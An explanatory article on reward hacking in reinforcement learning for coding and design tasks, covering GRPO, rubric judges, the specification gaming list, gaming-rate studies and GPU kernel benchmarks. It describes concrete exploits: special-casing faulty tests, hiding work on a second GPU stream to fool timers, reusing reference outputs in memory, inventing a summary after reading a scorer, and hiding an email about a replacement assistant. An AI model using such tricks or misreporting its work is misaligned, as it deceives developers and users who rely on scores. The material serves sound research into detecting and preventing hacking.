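# Reward hacking in reinforcement learning on software and design tasks with subjective grading

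## What reward hacking is, and why subjective grading invites it

Reward hacking is a failure of reinforcement learning in which a system earns a high score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common. The score stands in for something that people want but can rarely measure directly, so training can reinforce behaviour that scores well even when it isn't what people want.

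Developers of large language models apply this method to mathematics and programming puzzles, where a program can compare an answer with a known solution. Increasingly, they also apply it to work with no single right answer, such as web interfaces and large pieces of software. Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, argues that for today's coding systems, reliably checking a solution has become harder than producing one. Reward hacking also occurs in finished models. When Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems, opened a public tracker of model behaviour in December 2026, it reported hacking rates between 0.7% and 9.5% for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. iAfrica's news report on the tracker, *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, gives 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

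### How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Researchers call the model under training the policy, and they call one complete attempt at a task, with all its steps, a rollout. A common algorithm for updating the policy is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Each round begins with a task, say a request to write a function or build a web page. The policy produces a group of rollouts for that one task, and because a language model picks its words partly at random, the rollouts differ. The grader scores each of them. The algorithm then converts each score rᵢ into an advantage Aᵢ, which expresses how far the rollout stands above or below its own group:

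Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread. If four rollouts score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.28, so the best rollout has an advantage of about +1.4, the worst about −1.4, and the middle two zero. The update raises the probability of outputs that scored above the group's average and lowers the probability of those below it (*COPO*, 2025). GRPO also limits how far one update can shift these probabilities, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. The group mean replaces a second model of similar size that an older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs.

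In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, sampling 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, for a total of more than five million scored attempts. At that scale, the grader is almost always a program.

The formula compares a rollout only with others from the same group, so a grader that overrates every attempt by the same amount does no harm, because the mean rises with the scores and the advantages don't change. A grader that overrates some attempts more than others does harm, because it can reward hacking. If every rollout in a group has the same score, the advantages are zero and learning stalls. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) aims to reduce this problem.

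Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies rare successes. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a task and the grader gives each either 1 or 0. If eight attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of +1. If only one passes, its advantage is almost +3.9. When the task is too hard for the policy and the lone pass came from a trick, training reinforces the trick with that larger advantage. *Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write code for graphics processors, gives this as the likely reason hacking was frequent in its early runs with a small model. The model could not write working code, so attempts that copied the reference solution were probably the only ones to earn any reward.

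In its basic form, GRPO also assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a rollout. If a program with nine sound functions and one fake gets a high advantage, the update reinforces the fake along with the rest. Some training methods instead score individual steps, and others supply mid-task feedback, meaning any evaluation, critique or correction that arrives before the policy finishes the task.

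### Hacking, gaming and misjudgement

The proxy reward is the score that training uses. The intended quality is what the people who set the task want from the output, and they leave most of it unwritten. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call the difference between true value and proxy reward the "proxy gap". On their account, reward hacking occurs when training systematically shifts probability towards outputs that have a high proxy reward and a lower true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition, which is similar, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, along with theorems about when an imperfect proxy is safe to optimise.

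*Countdown-Code* (2026) makes the definition exact in a small laboratory task. The policy has to solve a number puzzle, and the proxy reward is 1 if a test file returns "True". A separate true reward, which the policy never receives, checks the output against the original puzzle. A rollout counts as a hack if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. The policy can hack the reward by changing the puzzle's numbers to fit a trivial answer, or by rewriting the test so that it always passes.

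No exact check exists for the quality of a medical answer or a web page. Researchers instead use a reference judge, a stronger judge or panel that they keep out of training, to test whether higher scores reflect better work. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) uses a panel of three leading models from different companies and treats its verdicts as a stronger reference rather than as the truth. Claims about reward hacking on open-ended work are therefore only as reliable as the reference judge, which can make mistakes just as the training grader can.

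Specification gaming is a wider term than reward hacking. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". It covers any optimiser, including a search program that never learns and a model that edits a failing test after its training has ended. Krakovna and her co-authors attribute the fault to the task specification, not the learning algorithm. They add that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss, so the same slightly wrong specification can become more dangerous as algorithms improve. Researchers use the terms loosely, and Wang and colleagues list specification gaming among several synonyms or near relatives of reward hacking.

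Reward hacking differs from misjudgement, in which a grader gives a wrong score to work that no process shaped to exploit it. For example, a test suite might try three inputs and pass a program that breaks on a fourth, which the program's writer never considered. The grader has made an error, but the program hasn't gamed the test. The Qwen Team draws this distinction within a single attempt. Ordinary false passes occur because tests check too little or check the wrong things, whereas a hacking agent actively exploits a leak, for instance by fetching the published fix from the internet.

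Training can turn a grader's misjudgement into reward hacking without the policy planning it. The update depends on the score, not the reason for it. An attempt that the grader overrated by accident has a high advantage, so later attempts resemble it a little more, and the grader overrates those as well. After some hundreds of rounds, the policy may reliably produce the feature that the grader first overrated by chance. The same output could count as misjudged work early in training and as a hack late in training, so a reader who has only the output may be unable to tell which it is. The course of the run is better evidence, especially a proxy reward that keeps climbing while the reference judge's scores stay flat.

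Grading errors that penalize correct work also distort training. When a correct program fails a faulty test, its advantage falls, and the policy learns to avoid that solution.

### What makes grading subjective

DeepSeek-AI graded mathematics and code with fixed rules, which compared the final answer with the known one or ran the program against prepared test cases. It did not use neural reward models (networks that learn to predict a preference score) for these tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Fixed rules could not judge whether answers to general questions were helpful, so the company trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another of its models had compared. It used this reward model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer exposure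 might lead to hacking.

A helpful answer or a good interface needs several qualities, and reasonable people weigh them differently. One reviewer of a web page may care most about whether the controls work, and another about whether the page looks modern. Much of what both want is never written down. For example, people who request a settings page don't think to specify that the switches must work. The Qwen Team observes that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes what they left out. A policy in training produces many counterexamples, but usually no person sees them.

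The common way to bring order to such grading is a rubric, a weighted list of criteria against which a grader scores an output. The grader is usually a judge, meaning a language model that scores outputs; some papers say "verifier". The judge decides for each criterion whether the output satisfies it, and the score is a weighted fraction:

score = (sum of the weights of the satisfied criteria) / (sum of all the weights)

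The result lies between 0 and 1. A rubric may also list faults, with negative weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a standard version that subtracts the weight of each fault in the output from the total, while Mahmoud and colleagues use one that gives credit for each fault the output avoids. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a plain right-or-wrong check is a rubric with a single criterion. Rubrics therefore extend the older method, and one rubric can include both objective and subjective criteria.

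Writing the criteria down makes their weighting visible, which is an improvement over a single overall score. But it also commits everyone to one set of weights and leaves out whatever the rubric's author forgot. If the scores are simply added, a response that misses a critical criterion can make up the lost points on easier ones, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes. An alternative is to group criteria and give credit for a group only if the output meets every criterion in it.

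A rubric score can be inflated for two reasons, which Mahmoud and colleagues measure separately. The judge may give credit for a criterion that better judges mark as unmet, or it may apply the rubric correctly but still favour the worse response because the rubric doesn't cover that response's flaws. A better judge helps mainly with the first problem.

### An invented example: two settings pages

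In a hypothetical case, a policy has to build a settings page for an app. The rubric has twenty equally weighted criteria, ten for function and ten for looks. Page A has working switches and a plain design, and it meets nine functional and seven visual criteria. Page B looks better, but its switches don't work, and it meets three functional and nine visual criteria.

The grader is a static judge, which means it receives only source code or screenshots, in this case a single screenshot. A switch that does nothing looks the same in a screenshot as one that works, so the judge gives both pages 0.9 for function.

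| | Function | Looks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page A, true | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Page B, true | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| Page A, as judged | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.80 |
| Page B, as judged | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |

The judge gives page A 0.80 and page B 0.90, although their true scores are 0.80 and 0.60. If these are the only two pages in the group, GRPO gives page B an advantage of +1 and page A an advantage of −1. The true scores would have swapped these advantages, so one wrong mark out of the judge's four reverses the direction of the update.

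Changing the weights would not put page A ahead. Both pages receive 0.9 for function, so looks alone decide the comparison, and page B wins under any weighting that gives looks some share of the score. With the true marks, page A wins if function counts for more than a quarter. Someone who gives function less than a quarter would prefer page B even knowing that its switches don't work, which is an unusual taste but not a mistake. Disagreement over weights and error in the marks are separate problems, though either can put page B on top.

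So far, the judge has only made a mistake, and the policy may have tried to connect page B's switches and failed. In the following rounds, though, the policy earns reward for improving the layout but not for making the switches work, because a screenshot can't show whether they do. Pages with good-looking controls that don't work become more common, and this is reward hacking. An interactive judge would prevent this because it clicks, types and navigates in the running program and scores what happens, so it could give page B a 0.3 for function.

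### The kinds of grader

Experiments on software, design and other open-ended work use five kinds of grader, and each leaves a different part of the intended quality unmeasured. A timer records how long a program takes to run, but even a precise time can mislead, since a program may be fast because it skips part of the work. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Researchers often add held-out tests, which the policy never sees, to check work that has passed the visible ones. A judge can assess prose, layout and other qualities that no test captures, but it is limited by what material it receives and how well it reads that material. A human grader can examine the output directly, but has limited time and may approve work that merely looks right. A user accepts a result, corrects it or complains about it in the course of real work.

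The Qwen Team compares graders on whether they are cheap enough for training, how much of the real intent they reflect, and whether they hold up against a policy that keeps improving. Unit tests (small automatic checks of a program's parts) are cheap and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of what people want. Judges are cheap and closer to the intent, but a policy can exploit them as it improves. Expert human review is faithful to the intent and hard to exploit, but it cannot scale. The team rates users as the most faithful graders because the intent is theirs. However, users can judge only what they notice, so a user who never tries a switch that does nothing will not report it.

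## The catalogue of specification gaming cases

Engineers ran into failures like these long before anyone trained a language model to write software. In April 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, collected 30 cases in a public spreadsheet. She took them from earlier lists by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson, Alex Irpan and others, put them into a common format, and created a form for anyone to submit more. Contributors later added another 20, and Krakovna and colleagues counted around 60 in their 2020 article. *Specification Gaming Examples*, an undated public copy of the list, has 62 entries. The oldest entries are about Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, and the newest comes from a 2021 paper.

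Krakovna includes a case only if the behaviour is clearly a hack, not just a poor or surprising solution. A simulated robot that walks badly would not qualify, but the list includes one that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground because the simulator's physics allowed it. Some entries are borderline, such as a simulated runner that hopped and dived to increase its reward. Each entry gives a title, a short description, the original source's title and authors, a credit for whoever passed the case on, and links, often to a video.

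The spreadsheet has no column for causes, but the 2020 article analyses them. It points out that exploiting a loophole can count as a success. Someone testing a learning algorithm on a video game wants to know whether it can maximise the score, so an agent that finds an unforeseen way to do so has passed. The same inventiveness produced Move 37, which surprised expert players when DeepMind's AlphaGo played it against the Go champion Lee Sedol, and which proved pivotal in that game. The article places Move 37 and the hacks on one spectrum and acknowledges that nobody has an objective way to separate them. In Go the final result settles the matter, but an unusual web page has no such result, so reviewers may disagree about whether it is a fresh design or a trick.

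### Six entries and their flaws

The list's best-known entry comes from Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which Amodei and Clark trained a reinforcement learning agent in 2016. They wanted the boat to finish the race as quickly as possible. Trainers often add reward for steps along the way, a practice called reward shaping, because an agent learns slowly if it is rewarded only for the final outcome. This agent earned reward for hitting green blocks along the track, and it learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly. If finishing earned 100 points and each lap of the circle earned 30, four laps would earn more than finishing.

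The flaw has an exact description. As Krakovna and colleagues note, shaping can change which behaviour is best unless it is "potential-based". In that form, the designer attaches a number Φ to every situation, for example the distance covered along the course, and pays the agent for the change in that number:

shaping reward = γ · Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

The factor γ is 1 or slightly less, and a value below 1 makes later reward count for slightly less than earlier reward. If γ is 1, any route that returns to its starting point earns a total of zero, because the agent loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out. With the green blocks, the agent gained reward on every lap and lost none. A bicycle-riding agent of 1998 had the same problem. It earned reward for progress towards a goal and received no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in a stable circle around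 the goal. Both cases show that shaping reward, a simple kind of mid-task feedback, can create a loophole that a score given only at the end would not have had.

Popov and colleagues (2017) wanted a robot arm to place a red Lego block on top of a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face while the arm was not touching the block. The arm flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking anything and was easier than picking the block up and placing it. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Omitting these requirements resembles leaving a criterion out of a rubric.

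Human judgement can avoid such omissions, because people often recognise a finished task more easily than they can define it. Christiano and colleagues (2017) therefore had people evaluate a simulated robot hand as it tried to grasp a ball, and used their feedback to train a reward model. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball. The raters had only one view and could not judge depth, so they approved because the hand seemed to be holding the ball. Their first approvals were mistakes, and training on them taught the hand the hack, although the list describes the hand as pretending. Later experiments have tested whether training can lead language models to mislead people who grade text and code.

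A robot can also fool an automatic judge of images. In work Singh described in 2019, researchers trained a classifier on pictures of a completed task and used its estimated probability of success as the reward. The robot was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. Instead, it moved its arm in a peculiar way that raised the estimate to 1.0 without solving the task. The classifier's training had included no failed attempts of that kind. A static judge of web pages has a similar weakness when training produces layouts unlike anything it has learned to mark down. Krakovna and colleagues observe that further feedback can correct a reward model after an agent exposes an error, but somebody has to notice the error first.

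The two entries closest to modern coding systems both concern GenProg, a program that repairs software by genetic search. It makes random changes to faulty code, keeps the variants that do better on the tests, and repeats the process. In the first case, which Weimer reported in 2013, the tests for a sorting program checked only that its output was in sorted order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no items out of order. A correct test would also have checked that the output contained exactly the items in the input.

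In the other repair, the tests compared the program's output with the correct output, which was stored in a text file. GenProg produced a program that deleted the file and printed nothing, so the comparison found no difference. The flaw was that the program under test could alter the file that the tests relied on. The remedy is to block the program's access to that file, since no extra condition on the output would solve the problem. The case is close to what the 2020 article calls reward tampering, in which an agent changes the stored form of its objective. The article's examples of tampering are hypothetical, such as an AI system that takes over the computer it runs on and sets its own reward to a high value.

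Many other entries involve bugs in simulators. An evolved program for landing aircraft created forces so large that the simulator's arithmetic overflowed and recorded them as zero, which gave the program a perfect score. Krakovna and colleagues argue that these cases matter outside simulators too, because they result from a false assumption that the designer never stated. They give the example of a traffic-directing system whose designers assume that the routing software has no security holes.

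### What a list of cases can show

The entries show that the failure recurs across very different methods. About 25 of the 62 involve evolutionary search or artificial evolution, and most of the others involve reinforcement learning. Eurisko won a fleet-design competition two years in a row by exploiting the competition's rules, for example by spending its whole budget on a huge number of stationary, defenceless ships. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds a case from ordinary supervised training, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Models trained to find pneumonia in chest scans learned to recognise which hospital had taken the scan, since some hospitals had more cases, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Some researchers would call this shortcut learning and reserve "reward hacking" for systems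 that learn from reward. Under either name, the case supports the view that the proxy causes the problem, not any single training algorithm.

Krakovna has also used the list to answer people who hear of one case and tend to reply that the designer could simply close that loophole. She finds that this reply becomes harder to maintain against 50 cases. In one entry, where the fix failed, a researcher studying self-copying computer programs wanted to stop them evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The programs evolved to recognise the inputs of the test environment and stop replicating there. When he randomised the inputs, the programs evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their replication, so some passed the test and replicated quickly afterwards.

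The list can't be used to estimate how often specification gaming happens. It records 62 cases from almost 40 years of work, but nobody recorded how many systems over that period did what their designers wanted. The selection also favours cases that make a good story, because people submit what strikes them as clever or funny and Krakovna keeps only the clear hacks. A program that games its tests in a dull way, or so well that no one notices, is unlikely to appear. The quality of the evidence varies too. Most entries cite papers, but one cites a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner and another cites a comment on an internet forum, and the list includes a warning that one supposed flaw in a video game may be an intended feature.

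Newer cases come mainly from language models. Rogero describes one from OpenAI that concerns style, where no test could settle what is right. The company trained a reward model to favour a "Nerdy" persona, and that model happened to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models in training learned to mention them, OpenAI used some of their outputs to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT picked up the habit. A far more serious case occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), staff of the evaluator METR and of Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked.

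### How often models exploit a flawed task

To measure the rate of specification gaming, researchers have to give models many chances to exploit a flaw and count how often they do. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, May 2026) does this with eight settings, three of which involve coding.

| Setting | Task | What counts as gaming |
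|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Help a customer, then share a link for rating the service | Leaving out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones |
| Data entry | Complete a set of tasks from text files, one of which is empty | Inventing an answer for the empty file and not reporting the problem |
| Email assistant | Decide which emails the user should read | Hiding an email about a replacement email assistant more often than a similar one about another product |
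| Sales | Record confirmed sales at the end of a quarter | Reaching the quota by recording an invalid sale |
| Coding, easy and hard (two settings) | Solve a programming problem when one test expects a wrong result | Submitting code that passes every test, including the wrong one |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | Answer a knowledge question | Choosing a wrong answer after being told that it will score well |
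| Multiple choice, rewarded action | Choose between two actions | Choosing the misaligned action because it earns a high reward |

The coding settings use deliberately faulty tests to identify hacks. For each of 80 problems, another language model altered one test so that it expected a subtly incorrect output. A correct program must fail that test, so a program that passes all the tests is a hack. The model being evaluated has three attempts and sees the expected and actual outputs after each one, so it can add a special case for the faulty test. In the default version, it can also give up with a "bailout" command.

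For customer service, no single conversation proves anything, since a model may leave out the link by oversight. The measure is a difference between two groups:

gaming rate = max(0, share of hostile customers not given the link − share of friendly customers not given the link)

If a model leaves out the link for 30% of hostile customers and 10% of friendly ones, its rate is the difference, 20%. The email setting uses the same kind of difference. The formula replaces negative values with zero, so chance alone can produce a small positive rate, and very low rates in these two settings mean little.

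Every leading model the team tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most settings. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest average rate of gaming, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In one data-entry run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 found that the article it had to summarise was missing. It read the scoring program, saw that the program checked only the format, and made up a summary in the right format.

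The study's main result is that models gamed more often after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The team compared four pairs of openly available models, in which developers had used this training to make the second model from the first: DeepSeek V3 and R1, Mistral Medium 3 and Magistral 1.2, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ-32B, and two versions of OLMo 3. The rate of gaming rose in all four pairs, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. OLMo had the smallest increase, which is unsurprising because its first version had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained this way. Averaged across models, the rate rose by 43% in the non-coding settings and roughly quadrupled (up 301%) in the coding ones.

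These are relative increases, so a rise from 2% to 8% counts as 300%. Part of the increase may also reflect greater ability. Before reinforcement learning, models had trouble making any progress on the data-entry task, and a model has to be able to complete a task in order to game it. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not inspect the leading companies' training data, so they cannot tell whether the models carried over exploits rewarded in training or acquired a general style of reasoning that leads to exploits. The larger increase on coding fits the first explanation, since all the pairs had trained on mathematics and code, but it would also fit a gain in coding skill.

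*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), by Kunvar Thaman, tests the same link on multi-step tasks that require tools. Rogero reports that Thaman also found an association between reinforcement learning and higher rates of hacking. This agreement strengthens the evidence for the link, although both studies rely partly on DeepSeek-V3.

More reasoning at the time of use had a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that all six models they tested gamed more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Each model also had at least one setting in which more effort reduced gaming. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with no reasoning.

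Instructions reduced gaming much more in some settings than in others. When the prompt told models to skip any data-entry task they couldn't solve, the gaming rate fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7%. An explicit ban on the relevant exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but made less difference in coding. Such a ban also requires the developer to know the exploit in advance, which people who set ordinary tasks usually don't. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks on invented data, found a much smaller benefit from a more general prompt about validity. Seven leading agents were judged to have hacked in 57.1% of runs, and the prompt reduced that by only 6.2 percentage points. Agents often submitted exploits they had recognised as invalid.

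The 57.1% figure is far above the 0.7% to 9.5% that Gray Swan's tracker gave for five models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The two projects used different tasks and models, so a rate from one is weak evidence of the rate under the other's conditions. *BAITBENCH* describes its result as a lower bound on how often agents will use a shortcut when one is available. That is open to doubt because its designers planted the shortcuts, and agents may overlook subtler ones in real research. Tests with planted flaws measure how often a model exploits an opportunity, but the rate in ordinary use also depends on how often opportunities arise.

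A few counts come from tasks without planted flaws. According to Rogero, the software company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming problems taken from real projects. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where Claude had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. The research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of real users' coding sessions for false claims of success and attempts to weaken monitoring or review, and rated nearly 2% of the transcripts as severe cases.

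The evidence on whether more capable models hack more often is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which also uses tests that no correct program can pass, found that they generally do, except among Claude models. SpecBench, a benchmark of long coding projects, found less hacking in more capable models. Task difficulty may explain some of the disagreement, since Thaman found that models that did not hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. A stronger model finds more exploits but has less need of them on tasks it can do properly.

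### How well models recognise hacks

Cursor's figure depends on a model that can tell a hack from honest work, and so does any training method that uses a judge to catch cheating. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), from the company Patronus AI, tested this ability in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*. They built TRACE, a benchmark of 517 coding session records, of which 249 are benign and 268 contain at least one hack. Sessions average about 26 messages.

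TRACE also sorts hacks into 54 kinds, a far finer division than the causes in the DeepMind article. In one large group, the agent games the tests by editing them, writing code that handles only the inputs they use, or making them look more thorough than they are. In another, it submits a poor solution that still meets a threshold, such as code with fixed answers or code padded with comments. The remaining groups include misusing leaked information and manipulating the environment the program runs in, for example by changing a time limit when the user had asked for faster code. About 39% of the sessions involve more than one kind.

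Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions from the taxonomy, with instructions to make each hack emerge gradually and the benign sessions hard to recognise as benign. Three software engineers then reviewed the sessions and accepted about 81%. Synthetic sessions can cover rare kinds of hack, but the number of each kind in TRACE is a design choice, so the benchmark measures detection and not how common hacking is.

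The team gave each of six models either one session at a time or a group of five or ten, and asked it to identify the hacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did best, with a score of 45% on single sessions and 63% in groups. The paper describes the second figure as the share of hacks that the model detected, but by its own definition the score is a macro F1, which combines two kinds of error. Precision P is the share of flagged sessions that really contain a hack, and recall R is the share of hacks that the model flags:

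F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 score for hacks and the F1 score for benign sessions. On the full set of 517 sessions, random guessing would score about 50%, while a detector that never raised a false alarm but caught only one hack in eight would score about 45%. A low score can therefore come from flagging too few sessions as well as from failing to tell hacks from benign sessions. Claude Opus 4.5 flagged too few. On single sessions, everything it flagged was a hack, but it missed most hacks. Its score rose by 34 percentage points when it received ten sessions together.

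Models were much better at identifying hacks that leave a visible mark in the code than hacks that depend on meaning. A second score, for naming the right kind of hack, ranged from about 0.6 to 0.95 for changes to tests and similar tricks, and from 0 to 0.4 for kinds such as leaked information, misuse of tools and manipulation of style. Human reviewers did well at both. The gap is a concern for subjective grading, where hacks that depend on meaning are more likely to matter.

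Deshpande and colleagues also read 34 sessions per model to see why detection failed. Detectors often treated a user's acceptance of a flawed solution as proof that nothing was wrong. They tended to excuse inefficient code if the coding agent had openly admitted the inefficiency. They also dismissed many degenerate solutions as ordinary bad engineering, even after the researchers gave them a more explicit definition of reward hacking.

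GRPO already produces several rollouts for each task, so a judge could use the advantage of groups by comparing them. But detectors identified hacks more accurately when 90% of the sessions in a group were benign than when only 25% were. If that carries over to training, a judge would work best while a hack is still rare in the group, and would become less reliable as the policy learned to use it in most of its rollouts.

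## Code scored on speed

A program can apparently score code on speed without a judge, by timing the code and comparing its output with a known answer. Researchers have tested this idea mainly on GPU kernels. A GPU, or graphics processor, performs thousands of small calculations at once, and a kernel is a program that runs on it to carry out an operation such as multiplying two matrices. AI companies depend on fast kernels, but few engineers can write them. Most kernels in these experiments are written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for its own GPUs, or in Triton, a simpler language based on Python.

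The usual test is KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks. Each task supplies a reference program in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library with ready-made kernels, and the model has to write a faster replacement. The test program runs both on the same random inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a small tolerance. If they do, it measures the time each one takes:

speedup = reference time / candidate time

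Training needs a single number for each attempt, so developers combine the correctness check with the speedup. *Kevin* gives an incorrect kernel 0 and a correct one 0.3 plus its speedup. The team settled on this formula after others failed. When kernels received some reward just for compiling or running, the model produced kernels that compiled but gave wrong results. When the reward for correctness was 1 instead of 0.3, the model focused on producing correct kernels and explored less for speed.

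### A timer that misses part of the work

Suppose a reference program takes 21 milliseconds and a new kernel takes 20. The true speedup is 21/20, or 1.05. If the timer misses most of the kernel's work and records only 1.05 milliseconds, the reported speedup is 21/1.05, or 20. The output is correct, so the kernel still passes the correctness check.

A GPU can process several queues of instructions, known as streams, at the same time. KernelBench timed work only on the main stream, so a kernel could put its work on a second stream and the timer would stop while that work was still running. In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report that 82 of the 250 kernels from their first training procedure did this, producing an entirely artificial 18-fold overall speedup. They changed the timer to wait for every stream. Their final system has an average speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

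A very large speedup can also be legitimate. In one KernelBench task, the reference program multiplies a diagonal matrix by another matrix in full, including all the zeros off the diagonal. CUDA-L1's code only scales each row of the second matrix, which gives the same answer 64 times as fast. A rule that rejected every speedup above 20-fold would have thrown out this result, one of the system's best.

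### The Sakana AI episode

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models wrote kernels and an evolutionary search built on the faster ones. The company claimed the system could make common PyTorch operations 10 to 100 times as fast. People outside the company tested the published kernels and soon disputed this. One reported that a supposedly very fast kernel was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana AI then acknowledged that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. It apologised and said it had strengthened the evaluation and would revise its paper.

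The system worked on KernelBench tasks, according to *AMDKernelVault* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). *Kevin* documents a memory flaw of this kind in KernelBench itself. The test program ran the reference first and the candidate immediately afterwards, so the candidate's output could be placed in memory that still held the reference's answer. A kernel that computed only part of the output would then pass, because the old answer filled in the rest, and it would run fast because it had done less work. The *Kevin* team fixed this by running the candidate first.

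Sakana AI's search found the flaw without changing the language models' weights, so the episode is specification gaming in the wider sense. It also shows that a correctness check offers little protection when the code under test shares memory with the correct answer. GenProg exploited a similar lack of separation when it deleted the file of correct outputs.

### How copying spreads in training

The simplest hack in kernel training is to reuse the reference program instead of writing a working kernel. *Kevin* reports three forms of this in early runs with a small model of 7 billion parameters. Some outputs called the PyTorch operation directly. Others wrapped a faulty CUDA kernel in an error handler that fell back on PyTorch when the kernel failed. The rest inherited everything from the reference program and added nothing.

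A copy of the reference is correct and exactly as fast, so it scores 0.3 + 1.0 = 1.3, while a serious attempt that doesn't compile scores 0. When the model is too weak for the task, the copy is often the only success in its group, and GRPO gives a lone success a large advantage. Suppose four attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the last is a copy. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so GRPO gives the copy an advantage of about +1.73 and each failed honest attempt about −0.58. Training therefore makes copying more likely and discourages attempts to write a real kernel.

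A more capable model reverses this. If three attempts are real kernels with a speedup of 1.8, they score 2.1 each while a copy still scores 1.3, so the copy's advantage is about −1.73. The team therefore replaced the small model with QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. It also gave zero reward to any output that contained PyTorch's ready-made operations, an error handler or the Python keyword "pass", which the inherited copies used. These checks are crude, since honest programs can contain error handlers too. They also could not have replaced the stronger model, because setting a copy's reward to zero turns a group of three failures and one copy into four zeros, which gives GRPO no training signal.

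With both changes, training raised the share of tasks with at least one correct kernel from 56% to 82%, and the average speedup of the best kernels from 0.53 to 1.10. The team gave each model 16 tries at every test task, with up to eight drafts per try. During training, Kevin wrote four drafts in a row and saw the errors or measured speed of each before writing the next. A version trained on single drafts solved just as many tasks but reached a speedup of only 0.85. This comparison covers correctness and speed, so it doesn't show whether this feedback made hacking more or less common.

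### The hacks in two later projects

*Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) describes training OpenAI's GPT-5 to write Triton kernels and identifies six types of hack.

| Hack | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | Calls the ready-made operation instead of a new kernel |
| Identity kernel | Calls the ready-made operation, then runs a kernel that only copies the result |
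| No-op kernel | Runs kernels that add zeros or multiply by ones |
| Unused output | Runs a new kernel and discards its result |
| Ghost optimisation | Has an optimised branch, but a condition always sends it to the ready-made operation |
| Forgotten kernel | Defines a new kernel and never calls it |

None of these depends on a false time. The output can be correct and the timer accurate, but no new kernel does any useful work. Such programs are attractive because of how the reward treats a merely adequate speed. A correct kernel earns

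reward = 1 / (1 + e^−(speedup − 0.8))

and an incorrect one earns 0. A program that only matches the baseline therefore earns about 0.55 out of a maximum of 1. Doubling the speed raises this to about 0.77, which adds much less than the step from a broken kernel to a copy. After training, the share of problems that GPT-5 solved on its first attempt rose from 43.7% to 77.0%, but the average speedup rose only from 0.73 to 0.81, which is still slower than the baseline. Tehrani and colleagues put this down partly to the reward's weak emphasis on speed and partly to the harder problems that the trained model could now solve.

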